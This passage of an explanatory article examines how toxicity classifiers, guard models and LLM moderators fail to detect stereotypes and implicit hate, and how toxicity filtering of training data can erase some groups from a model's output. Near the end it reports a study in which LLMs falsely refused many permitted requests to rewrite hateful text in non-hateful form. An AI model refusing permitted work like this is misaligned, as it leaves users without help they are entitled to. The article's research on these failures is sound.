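A researcher could instead compare the average toxicity scores of the two groups. This uses information about who received which stories, and it can reveal a difference if the score varies with the stereotype. Suppose the classifier gives expedition stories 0.05, perhaps because they mention danger, and gives comforting stories 0.01. The sons' stories then average 0.034 and the daughters' 0.026.

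The gap of 0.008 is the difference in how often the groups get a leading hero (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) multiplied by the difference in score between the two kinds of story (0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04). If the two kinds of story score the same, the gap is zero, however large the difference in how often the groups get a leading hero. A researcher who does see a gap still doesn't know what caused it, because the sons' stories might just contain more storms. The comparison also makes the sons' stories look slightly more toxic, even though the harm is that daughters are missing out on expeditions.

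Akyürek and colleagues found that the results of such comparisons can depend on the classifier. They had GPT-3 complete sentence openings about women and men from Wikipedia, then divided one group's average toxicity score by the other's. At one setting the ratio was 1.83 with Detoxify and 0.85 with Perspective, so the group with the more toxic texts under one classifier had the less toxic texts under the other. The same reversal occurred at the other three settings. With a different set of openings, the two classifiers' results always matched on which group scored higher.

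Some of the toxicity in these completions had little to do with how the text portrayed its subject. Detoxify gave 0.98 to a sentence in which a bride is the victim of a violent crime, which is disturbing but doesn't demean brides. Models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce far less of this sort of text. If anything, that makes the comparison less useful for children's stories, because groups can't differ much when all their scores are close to zero.

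### From a difference to a harm

Stories requested for a family in Norway will probably contain more snow than stories for a family in Kenya, and that difference doesn't need correcting. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object to treating every difference between groups as unfair. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models that they reviewed, 32 gave a model a better score for treating groups the same. They think tests that only look for associations, such as which jobs a model gives to women and men, are useful for finding places to investigate. But such tests don't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. The log ratio of 0.41 has the same limitation, though it is a good reason to read the stories and ask what a fair distribution would be.

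Researchers also cannot rely on their own sense of what counts as a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States whether they associated 80 kinds of object with women or men. Only 13, including handbags and trucks, were seen as stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody saw a stereotype in the keyboard, which earlier researchers had used as an example of a stereotypically male object. Le Jeune and colleagues asked British participants to rate associations that the researchers had found in generated stories, and only 15% counted as harmful. The tendency for old characters to be retired, for example, counted as harmless.

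Leading an expedition is a better candidate than a keyboard, since the belief that boys lead is familiar. But the size of the difference also matters. A daughter who hears one of the invented stories every night hears about 146 stories a year in which the hero leads, and a son hears about 219. The log ratio doesn't measure whether those 73 extra expeditions affect a child, so finding out would take evidence about children.

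*Language (Technology) is Power*, by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), asks researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the methods often did not fit the stated concerns. For example, 30 papers cited the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They warn that researchers may end up measuring whatever is convenient. Toxicity scores are convenient, which may be why they are used in studies whose real concern is stereotyping.

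Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the underlying problem using two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something a researcher wants to measure but can't observe directly, and an operationalisation is the procedure used to measure it indirectly. In one of their examples, American healthcare models selected patients for extra help using the predicted cost of their care (the operationalisation) in place of how much care they needed (the construct). Black patients had often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore still underestimate Black patients' needs.

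Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking, among other things, whether a measure covers everything that belongs to the construct. If the construct is "these stories offer girls and boys the same roles", a toxicity score covers none of it. The log ratio does better, but it needs the same check. Someone must decide what counts as leading, and counting words can get this wrong. Muthukumarana and colleagues count words across all the characters in a story, so a king who orders everyone about would raise the agency count of a daughter's story even if its heroine never left the kitchen.

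## Tests of classifiers on prejudice expressed without abusive words

A check that examines one story at a time cannot detect prejudice that appears only as a pattern across stories. When prejudice is contained in a single text, researchers can test whether a classifier detects it. They run the classifier on texts that people have labelled as prejudiced or harmless, then count the prejudiced texts it passes and the harmless ones it flags.

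*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this for five commercial services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. (It is a different paper from *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, whose first author is also called Hartmann.) The labels marked hateful or toxic text, which is nastier than anything in Elsie's story, so a classifier that does badly here is unlikely to do well on gentler material.

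### Misses in five commercial services

The audit used four collections of text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. In two of them, Civil Comments and HateXplain, the hostility is mostly open. Civil Comments is the set of reader comments that Jigsaw published, and HateXplain contains short posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with nationalists.

The other two collections focus on implicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts from Twitter, offensive Reddit forums and white supremacist sites, along with some possible microaggressions, which are everyday slights that the speaker may not intend. ToxiGen consists of sentences that a language model wrote, many of which demean a group without using a slur. In one, a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Hartmann and colleagues used only ToxiGen sentences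 that human reviewers had checked.

| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | about 54% | 6% | 53% | 9% |
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% |

The paper reports that OpenAI's classifier missed 33% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but this conflicts with the other figures in the same row. The classifier's accuracy was 70.3%, so it got 29.7% of the texts wrong. Because half the texts were hateful, 29.7% must be the average of its error rates on hateful and harmless texts. If it flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts, it must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

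Google missed the fewest hateful texts, mainly because it flagged so many texts, hateful or not. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it marked 385 as toxic. Perspective almost never flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones.

With these error rates, a pass from Perspective is only weak evidence that a text of this kind is harmless. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are hateful in the way ToxiGen's hateful texts are. Perspective would pass about 75 of the hateful texts and 889 of the 900 harmless ones. About 8% of the texts that passed would be hateful, compared with 10% before the check. On Civil Comments, Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, the check would reduce the share from 10% to just over 2%.

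Civil Comments is a favourable test for Perspective because Jigsaw published the collection, and Perspective may have been trained on some of the same comments. But that can't be the only reason for the gap, because Amazon's service also missed far fewer of the toxic texts in Civil Comments (8%) than in ToxiGen (52%).

The threshold explains some of Perspective's misses. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, which is the chance that a hateful sentence scores higher than a harmless one. Many of the hateful sentences it missed must therefore have scored higher than most harmless ones but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but would also have produced more false positives. To choose a threshold for stories, a researcher would need labelled stories.

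Also, some of the texts counted as misses may not be hateful. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged that 11% of the texts Perspective was counted as missing weren't hateful, and were unsure about another 12%. If the 11% share applied to ToxiGen alone, removing those texts would lower Perspective's miss rate only from 75% to about 73%.

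Results also varied by target group. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.90 for texts about women but 0.72 for texts about Latino people. The figure for women comes from only about 200 sentences. Still, the difference suggests that a classifier could be better at detecting hostility to women than hostility to a national or ethnic group, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

### Words that raise and lower the score

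The misses and the false positives probably have the same cause. A classifier learns which words tend to appear in texts that people have labelled as abusive. These words include slurs, but also the ordinary names of groups that are often targets of abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues selected posts from HateXplain that contained a word such as "Muslim" or "Islam", and 97% of them were labelled hate speech. A rule that flagged all of these posts for containing such a word would be right 97% of the time while ignoring everything else in them. The same rule would flag a bedtime story about a Muslim family preparing for Eid and miss a hateful post that never named its target.

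Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described this problem in 2018. To measure it, they wrote thousands of simple sentences, half toxic and half harmless, that differed only in the group they named. Hartmann and colleagues used these sentences and some from HateXplain to test whether commercial services still had the problem. They swapped one word at a time, such as "gay" for "straight" or "Jewish" for "Christian", and compared the scores. This method applies the idea of matched prompts to a classifier's input.

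Averaged over the five services, "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The word "gay" raised scores much more, by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart. The bias did not affect every minority, since "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33. Words for women made little difference. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

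A second experiment hid words in misclassified texts to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. Words like "gay", "Jews" and "Hindu" were among the main reasons the services flagged harmless texts. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 named a group.

In hateful texts that the services passed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed the verdict towards harmless. Bedtime stories contain many such words. Tom is "the bravest boy in the valley", and Elsie is "lovely and kind". If classifiers treat stories as they treat short posts, these words would help keep the score low whatever the story implied about boys and girls.

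The researchers who reread the sample of mistakes also recorded what kind of text each one was. Their sample contained 928 false positives and 1,086 misses:

- Neutral mentions of a group made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives.
- Counter-speech, which opposes hateful remarks and often quotes them, made up 6% to 9%.
- Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility, made up 10% for OpenAI and none for Perspective or Google.
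- Implicit hate speech made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and hateful texts with positive wording made up another 4% to 9%.

These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show how often a service wrongly flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. Calculating that would also require a count of the examples the service handled correctly. Such errors clearly happen, though, and they matter for stories because a character who answers a bully by repeating what the bully said is using counter-speech.

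Both kinds of error can occur in the same set of stories. A researcher who set a very low threshold to catch stereotypes might remove a harmless story about a boy's gay uncle but keep the one about Elsie, which names no group that attracts much abuse online. Developers who use these scores to filter a language model's training data can make the same mistakes on a much larger scale.

### Stereotypes with the group removed

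In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues divided implicit hate speech into six types: grievances about the supposed mistreatment of white people, incitement to violence, claims that a group is inferior, irony, threats, and stereotypes or misinformation. Only the last resembles what researchers have found in bedtime stories, and even those posts came from hate groups. A high miss rate for implicit hate speech as a whole could therefore be due more to irony or coded threats than to stereotypes.

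Marchiori Manerba and colleagues built the SoFA collection, which consists entirely of stereotypes, for the study described earlier. They started with SBIC, whose annotators had written out in plain words what each offensive post implied about its target, and had 11,349 statements after cleaning. They then ran a hate speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. The classifier scored 974 statements, or 8.6%, above 0.5, the threshold for counting a statement as hateful.

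This result is not a miss rate of 91%, because the researchers had removed the original group from each sentence so that they could combine each stereotype with many different groups. "Women stir up drama" became "stir up drama", which demeans nobody in particular. Neither the classifier nor a human reader could use the name of a group as a clue. The researchers also had no human labels saying which statements were hateful, so nobody can say how many of the other 10,375 the classifier should have marked.

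The result is still useful because it shows how little hostile wording a plainly stated stereotype contains. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues conclude that stereotypes and hate speech are different phenomena that need separate detection methods. A better hate speech classifier might detect more of the implicit hate in ToxiGen and still correctly classify "stir up drama" as not hateful.

### Large language models as moderators

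These results all come from classifiers trained on labelled examples, or from services whose workings are mostly secret. An LLM can instead read a text and answer a question about it, such as whether it is hateful. In principle this should help with implicit hate speech, because an LLM can often infer what people mean when they avoid saying it openly.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested 12 systems on two versions of the same hostile opinions. The first version consisted of 4,745 real posts, some openly hateful and some implicit. The second expressed the same opinions as calm arguments about things like safety or tradition, with no slurs or threats. On average, the systems detected 77% of the original posts but only 44% of the calm versions. Some did much better than others:

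| System | Original posts detected | Calm versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general LLM) | 97% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini (general LLM) | 92% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard model) | 82% | 61% |
| HateBERT, IMSyPP version (trained classifier) | 78% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (general LLM) | 83% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (guard model) | 71% | 17% |
| HateRoBERTa (trained classifier) | 69% | 12% |

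The six general LLMs in the study detected 61% of the calm versions on average, compared with 17% for the three trained classifiers. However, DeepSeek's much larger model did slightly worse than the best trained classifier. The guard models also varied widely, even though they are built specifically to detect harmful text.

The best systems may be closer to the highest achievable detection rate than they appear. Three people read a sample of the calm versions, and a majority agreed that only 85% expressed a hostile view that a reader could infer. A perfect detector might therefore flag only about 85%. Su and colleagues also made two sets in which the hostility was more heavily disguised, and GPT-5-mini detected about half the texts in them. In the most disguised set, the human readers found a hostile view in only 64% of the texts.

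The more serious problem is that the study did not measure false positives. A program that labelled every text hateful would get a perfect score, and Google's results in the 2024 audit show that a real product can come close to this. Gemma's 74% might reflect accurate detection of prejudice or a tendency to flag anything about an ethnic or religious group.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, did count false positives, and they used a much more realistic sample. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The sample represented ordinary Twitter traffic in eight languages, so hateful tweets were rare, at an average of 0.29%. The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score, several open classifiers and GPT-5.1, which they asked for a verdict without showing it any examples.

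None of the classifiers could find most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged weren't hateful. The trained classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful, and about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

In a million tweets, about 2,900 would be hateful. A moderator who read the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores would find about half of the hateful ones, along with more than 30,000 others. The real figures differ between languages. Reading only the highest-scoring tweets is still far more efficient than reading all million, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what people should read first.

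Much of this difficulty arises because hate speech is rare, so a detector with the same error rates would do better on a set of stories in which obvious stereotypes were common. Tonneau and colleagues tested detection of hate speech in general, including openly abusive speech, so their results don't show how well GPT-5.1 detects prejudice in polite language.

Moderation models can also disagree about the same text. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's moderation endpoint with two guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. OpenAI's endpoint flagged the tweet "I just saw a woman masterfully parallel park thats a first for me", but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma passed it. The tweet contains no rude words and praises the driver, but the joke depends on the stereotype that women can't park. Only ShieldGemma flagged another joke, about not trusting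 women who commentate on American football.

Two jokes are too few to show which model is best, but the results fit a wider pattern. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier studies in which LLMs often disagreed markedly about the same content, and concludes that they don't share a single, stable idea of hate speech. Two research teams that checked the same stories with different LLMs might therefore get different results, even if both models were capable.

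Machlovi and colleagues also trained their own model, SafePhi, on ten human-labelled collections. On new examples from those collections, its F1 (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI and 0.74 for Llama Guard. This comparison favoured SafePhi because it was trained on the same collections. On a separate set of implicitly offensive texts, all three scored 0.56. Training a model to match one set of human labels does not guarantee that it will recognise subtle prejudice in other texts.

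LLMs have therefore narrowed the gap on implicit hate speech, but it is hard to say by how much. The studies with the most encouraging detection rates did not count false positives, and the most realistic study did not measure implicit hate separately. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, so the gap may now be smaller than in these studies.

### Human ratings of gender bias

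Hate speech is only a rough substitute for the stereotypes in children's stories. Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, where they asked people directly about gender bias. They used GPT-3.5 to write 1,000 sentences, ranging from neutral to openly sexist. Many read like lines from a story, such as one in which a kind grandfather keeps telling his grandsons that boys don't cry.

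People find it hard to rate bias consistently on a numerical scale, so the researchers asked for comparisons. They recruited 20 people at Microsoft Research India, showed them four sentences at a time, and asked them to choose the most and the least negatively biased. Every sentence appeared in eight different groups of four, and at least two people judged each group.

A sentence's score was the share of judgements in which raters chose it as the most biased, minus the share in which they chose it as the least biased. A sentence chosen as most biased in 12 of 16 judgements and never as least biased would get 0.75. The researchers then converted the scores from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.75 would become 0.875. To check reliability, they repeatedly split the judgements into two random halves and compared the resulting scores. The correlation was 0.86, so the raters were fairly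 consistent as a group.

They then compared these ratings with scores from several automatic systems. A correlation of 1 would mean a system's scores rose in a straight line with the human ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| System and what it measured | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, gender bias | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, gender bias | 0.71 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.44 |
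| Perspective, toxicity | 0.32 |
| Perspective, insult | 0.26 |
| Perspective, severe toxicity | 0.18 |
| Perspective, profanity | 0.14 |
| Perspective, threat | 0.04 |

Sentences that raters judged more biased tended to get higher toxicity scores from Perspective, but the relationship was weak. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with the toxicity score accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the raters' judgments. For the identity attack score, the figure is about 20%.

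The range of sentences probably raised Perspective's correlation. The sentence at the top of the scale was a statement that men are the superior gender and women are weak and emotional, which is an attack on a group as well as a stereotype. A set of bedtime stories would contain few sentences like that, so the correlation might well be lower.

GPT-4 did far better, with a squared correlation of 0.66. But it had two advantages over Perspective: the researchers asked it directly about gender bias and showed it eight sentences with their human ratings. This is a fair test of what GPT-4 can do, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from a better question. A general LLM asked only whether a story is "toxic" might do no better than Perspective.

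GPT-4 also made mistakes with subtler sentences. One described a trip that took ages because "she" insisted on stopping at every rest area and took forever to get ready. The human raters scored it 0.61, while GPT-4 scored it 0.25 and called the bias slight. The raters and GPT-4 agreed more closely on the sentence in which the grandfather states his stereotype outright, scoring it 0.65 and 0.82 respectively.

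All of these tests used texts that were much shorter than a typical story and not written for children. ToxiGen's sentences average 18 words and the Civil Comments examples 48, while even Tom's very short story has 78. Longer texts give a classifier more evidence, but they can surround a single stereotyped remark with many harmless sentences, so it isn't obvious whether stories would be easier or harder to classify.

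Even a classifier that matched the human ratings perfectly would probably pass Elsie's story. One of the 1,000 sentences describes a woman who is happy that a shirt she has mended no longer has a hole. This is a mild domestic stereotype, much like Elsie helping with breakfast, and the human raters gave it 0.29, within the range that Hada and colleagues describe as largely neutral.

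## What filtering for low toxicity does to a language model

Developers use toxicity classifiers to change language models as well as to test them. They can remove high-scoring text before training a model or discard high-scoring answers before anyone reads them. Both make the model's output less toxic, but the effect on bias is less clear. Elsie's story would pass through any of these filters with its stereotype intact. Filtering could even increase bias if it removes harmless text about some groups more often than about others.

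### Three places to filter

A developer can filter the training text by scoring each document for toxicity and leaving out those above a threshold. A developer can also filter the model's output. The model generates several answers to the same request, a classifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the lowest score.

The developer can also intervene while the model generates text. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A second program can shift these probabilities away from toxic continuations.

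Suppose a story has reached the words "The ferryman turned to Tom and shouted". A model trained on filtered text is less likely to produce an insult here because its training data contained few of them. Steering during generation would make "idiot" less probable and "hello" more probable. An output filter would let the model finish the story, then discard it if the ferryman swore.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind compared all three methods in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and others on C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. Their output filter chose from up to four continuations, and their steering method, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal state as it generated text.

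### Lower scores and human ratings

Welbl and colleagues tested the models with sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and they recorded how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 44% | 87% |
| Steering | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
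| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after strong filtering, most of the remaining high scores were false positives. Welbl and colleagues report that among continuations scoring above 0.75, Perspective's average stayed at around 0.85 however strongly they filtered, while the average human toxicity rating fell almost to zero. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

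High scores become unreliable once filtering has removed most of the toxic texts, because most of the remaining high scores then belong to harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. The same happens on a website with few toxic comments. Filtering further to lower the score would mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether more filtering would reduce toxicity at all or only worsen the side effects.

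### Worse performance on some groups and dialects

As a side effect, the strictest training filter made the model worse at predicting real text. It raised the loss on C4 from 2.37 to 2.66, slightly higher than the loss of an unfiltered model about a third of the size. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

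Filtering the training text worsened the model's predictions unevenly. Before filtering, the loss was almost identical for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for the sentences about female actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

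Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They tested further training on non-toxic comments, two kinds of steering and an output filter, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. PPLM, one of the steering methods, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-associated English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

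Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for white-associated English. With GeDi, the other steering method, the ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting plotted, though steering that strong worsens a model's performance in any dialect.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the new models' continuations with GPT-2's originals. All four methods made the continuations more likely to change the subject when the opening was in African-American English. They attribute this to the classifiers' training data, in which people had disproportionately labelled this dialect and mentions of minorities as toxic.

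A casual check of the output might not reveal any of this. The raters employed by Welbl and colleagues found almost no difference between filtered and unfiltered models in grammar or comprehensibility. Both studies show that filtering made models worse at handling text about or by certain groups, which is itself a bias. But neither tested for stereotypes, so they don't show whether the filtered models stereotyped those groups more.

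### Harm by omission

A model can treat a group badly by leaving it out. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless children's stories, 100 of them about Muslim families, and removes every story that a toxicity classifier flags. The classifier wrongly flags 40 of the stories about Muslim families and nine of the other 900. (These numbers are invented.)

Of the developer's remaining 951 stories, 60 (6.3%) are about Muslim families, down from 10% before filtering. If a model trained on them keeps the same proportions, children will read about Muslim families about a third less often. The portrayals may also become less detailed. The classifier probably flagged the stories that used the word "Muslim" most, such as one about preparing for Eid or one in which a girl answers a bully. The remaining stories may mention the family's religion only in passing.

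None of the original stories was abusive, but the classifier flagged 4.9% of them. It would flag almost none of the new ones, so the toxicity results look excellent.

Filtering could also change the balance of stereotypes. If a giant sneers that girls can't climb and the heroine proves him wrong, the filter might remove the story because of the sneer but keep Elsie's. The model would then learn from a collection with a larger share of stories like Elsie's.

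This is an inference, because neither Welbl and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used children's stories or counted the characters in a model's output. A large model might also learn about Muslim families from text that the filter did not remove. Researchers could test this inference by training the same model with and without the filter, giving both versions matched prompts, and comparing who appears in the stories and what they do.

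A filter can remove most stories about one group of characters while barely raising a language model's loss, so finding the omission requires counting the characters. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter keeps every possible text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by no more than −ln(ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of 200-token stories about girls and boys, and a filter discards 90% of the girls' stories but none of the boys'. Only one in 11 of the remaining stories would be about girls, but the loss would rise by at most −ln(0.1)/200, or about 0.012, compared with the 0.29 that the strictest training filter added.

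### Filters and models since 2025

The two 2021 studies used models that are now very old, and the strictest training filter was much harsher than those developers are known to use. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several published filters to web pages and counted the mentions of real people each one removed. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% of mentions of Western women and 0.11% of mentions of Western men. The classifier used to build Dolma, an open collection of training text, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. A list of banned words removed 4.2% and 2.3%.

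The toxicity filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but they removed few of either. Some of the gap came from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. Filters for writing quality had a much larger effect, and they removed men more often. One removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. The overall effect on the largest commercial models is hard to estimate because many developers publish little about how they filter.

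The bias against dialect has persisted. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than white-associated English.

Guard models show a similar bias. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 30% of sentences that mentioned women and 19% of those that mentioned men. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 57% and 42%. These rates are high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged. Sexual content may again explain part of the gap between women and men. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 91% of those that the guard models flagged. But the researchers had chosen many of the 500 because the systems disagreed on them,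 so the guard models' usual error rate is probably lower.

LLMs can also avoid text about some groups of people without a separate filter. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine LLMs refused between 3% and 32% of requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate. They refused most often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology.

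Reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones, may contribute to this avoidance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score more than 7,000 possible answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The models ranked the answer "Black people" about 6,600th on average, while visitors to a website where people rank the same items placed it about 200th.

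Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models give lower scores to the names of groups because those words often appear in offensive answers. The website's visitors don't represent the public, and a one-phrase answer is very different from a story, but a developer who rewarded a story generator for low toxicity could likewise push it to leave groups out.

These results suggest that uneven filtering and avoidance continue, but none comes from repeating the 2021 experiments on a leading current model. Some researchers doubt that filtering training text is the best way to reduce toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training data of small models. The models became more toxic, but also easier to steer away from toxic output. After steering, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text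 were less toxic than a model trained with none.

### Less hostility but persistent stereotypes

Filtering may remove some stereotypes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African-American English to judge texts from C4 before and after it was filtered with a list of banned words. A smaller share of the filtered texts reinforced stereotypes about the dialect's speakers, though the share was still 24.5%. These figures are very uncertain because the judges agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict.

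More evidence comes from alignment training, in which developers train a model further to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. This training discourages open hostility, though it targets much more than toxicity. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two small Llama models through it. Their agreement with openly stated stereotypes declined, almost to zero in the larger model, while stereotyped associations in indirect tests stayed about the same. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites other studies with similar results.

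Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that indirect bias could increase after alignment training. They asked Llama 3 70B to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word about half the time. Llama did so 64% of the time before alignment training and 91% afterwards, even though its agreement with openly stated versions of the same associations fell from 50% to 8%.

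Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, so its safeguards against racism don't activate. If so, some of the 91% may reflect associations with the colour and not with Black people. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time. The study is good evidence that direct questions can fail to reveal an association, but weaker evidence that alignment training makes models more racist.

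### One classifier as filter and judge

In the invented collection of 1,000 stories, the filter removed exactly the stories that the classifier would have rated as toxic. If the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, the classifier's mistakes count as improvements. A model that never mentions Muslim families would score even better.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in their paper on Perspective's closure. Researchers have used Perspective to filter training text, label examples for new classifiers and grade the resulting models. A model that inherits Perspective's errors can then score well because the test contains the same errors. They base this argument on a review of published research and did not measure how much the circularity inflates scores. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues suggest that the circularity doesn't account for the whole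 improvement.

Welbl and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using a separate classifier to filter the model's output. However, they chose Perspective to filter the training text because it most closely matched the automatic test. The separate classifier wasn't fully independent either, since they had trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments collection. Classifiers trained on similar labels may well make the same mistakes, so counting the Muslim families in the stories is a better way for a developer to check whether a filter has removed them.

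## Children's story studies that used a toxicity score as a safety check

Three research teams have checked machine-written children's stories with a toxicity classifier. Each wanted to know whether the stories were suitable for children, a much broader question than whether they contain abuse.

### Old fairy tales and early language models

In the earliest of the three studies, *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Bhandari and Brennan collected 132 published stories for children aged three to thirteen. Of these, 122 were old folk and fairy tales from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the other ten had come out since 2000.

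They then generated 6,100 stories with three models that are very small by current standards. OPT and LLaMA only continue text, so the researchers gave them the first sentence, 256 tokens or 512 tokens of each old tale. Alpaca follows instructions, so they asked it for a children's story, with or without the title of an old tale.

Bhandari and Brennan ran Detoxify on every sentence and reported the percentage of sentences in each band of scores. A single vile sentence therefore shows up in the top band however many harmless ones surround it. But Detoxify scores each sentence without its context, so a wolf's threat to eat a little pig gets the same score whether or not the pig is safe in a brick house.

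The old tales scored higher than the modern ones on all six of Detoxify's measures, which include threats, insults and identity hate. The modern stories contained no identity hate. The researchers conclude that writers have become more careful about the language they use for children, and argue that the small number of modern stories can't explain the difference because the study compared percentages.

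Percentages correct for the different sizes of the two collections, but not for chance. If one old tale in 20 contained a sentence of identity hate, ten old tales picked at random would include no such sentence about 60% of the time. So the finding about identity hate could be due to chance, even if the general trend towards gentler language is real.

The stories by OPT and LLaMA scored about as high as the old tales, and their scores rose when the researchers gave the models more of a tale to continue. Alpaca's stories scored closer to the modern ones, but Alpaca produced a lot of text that Detoxify rated as obscene when the request included an old title, and none otherwise.

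Bhandari and Brennan suggest that Alpaca may have memorized the titles or picked up a pattern from other text in the request. Vocabulary may also be a cause, since old tales often feature an ass or a cock, and a classifier trained on online comments could easily mistake either word for swearing. The researchers quote none of the sentences, so it isn't clear how many were actually obscene.

They say in their introduction that a trustworthy model minimizes both biases and harmful content. They also compared the stories' topics and sentence structures, but they did not measure bias. The toxicity results can't substitute for that measurement, because a tale in which a princess answers an ogre's threats and escapes from his tower could easily score higher for toxicity than one in which she waits politely for a prince.

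### An average of 0.06 for 5,531 bedtime stories

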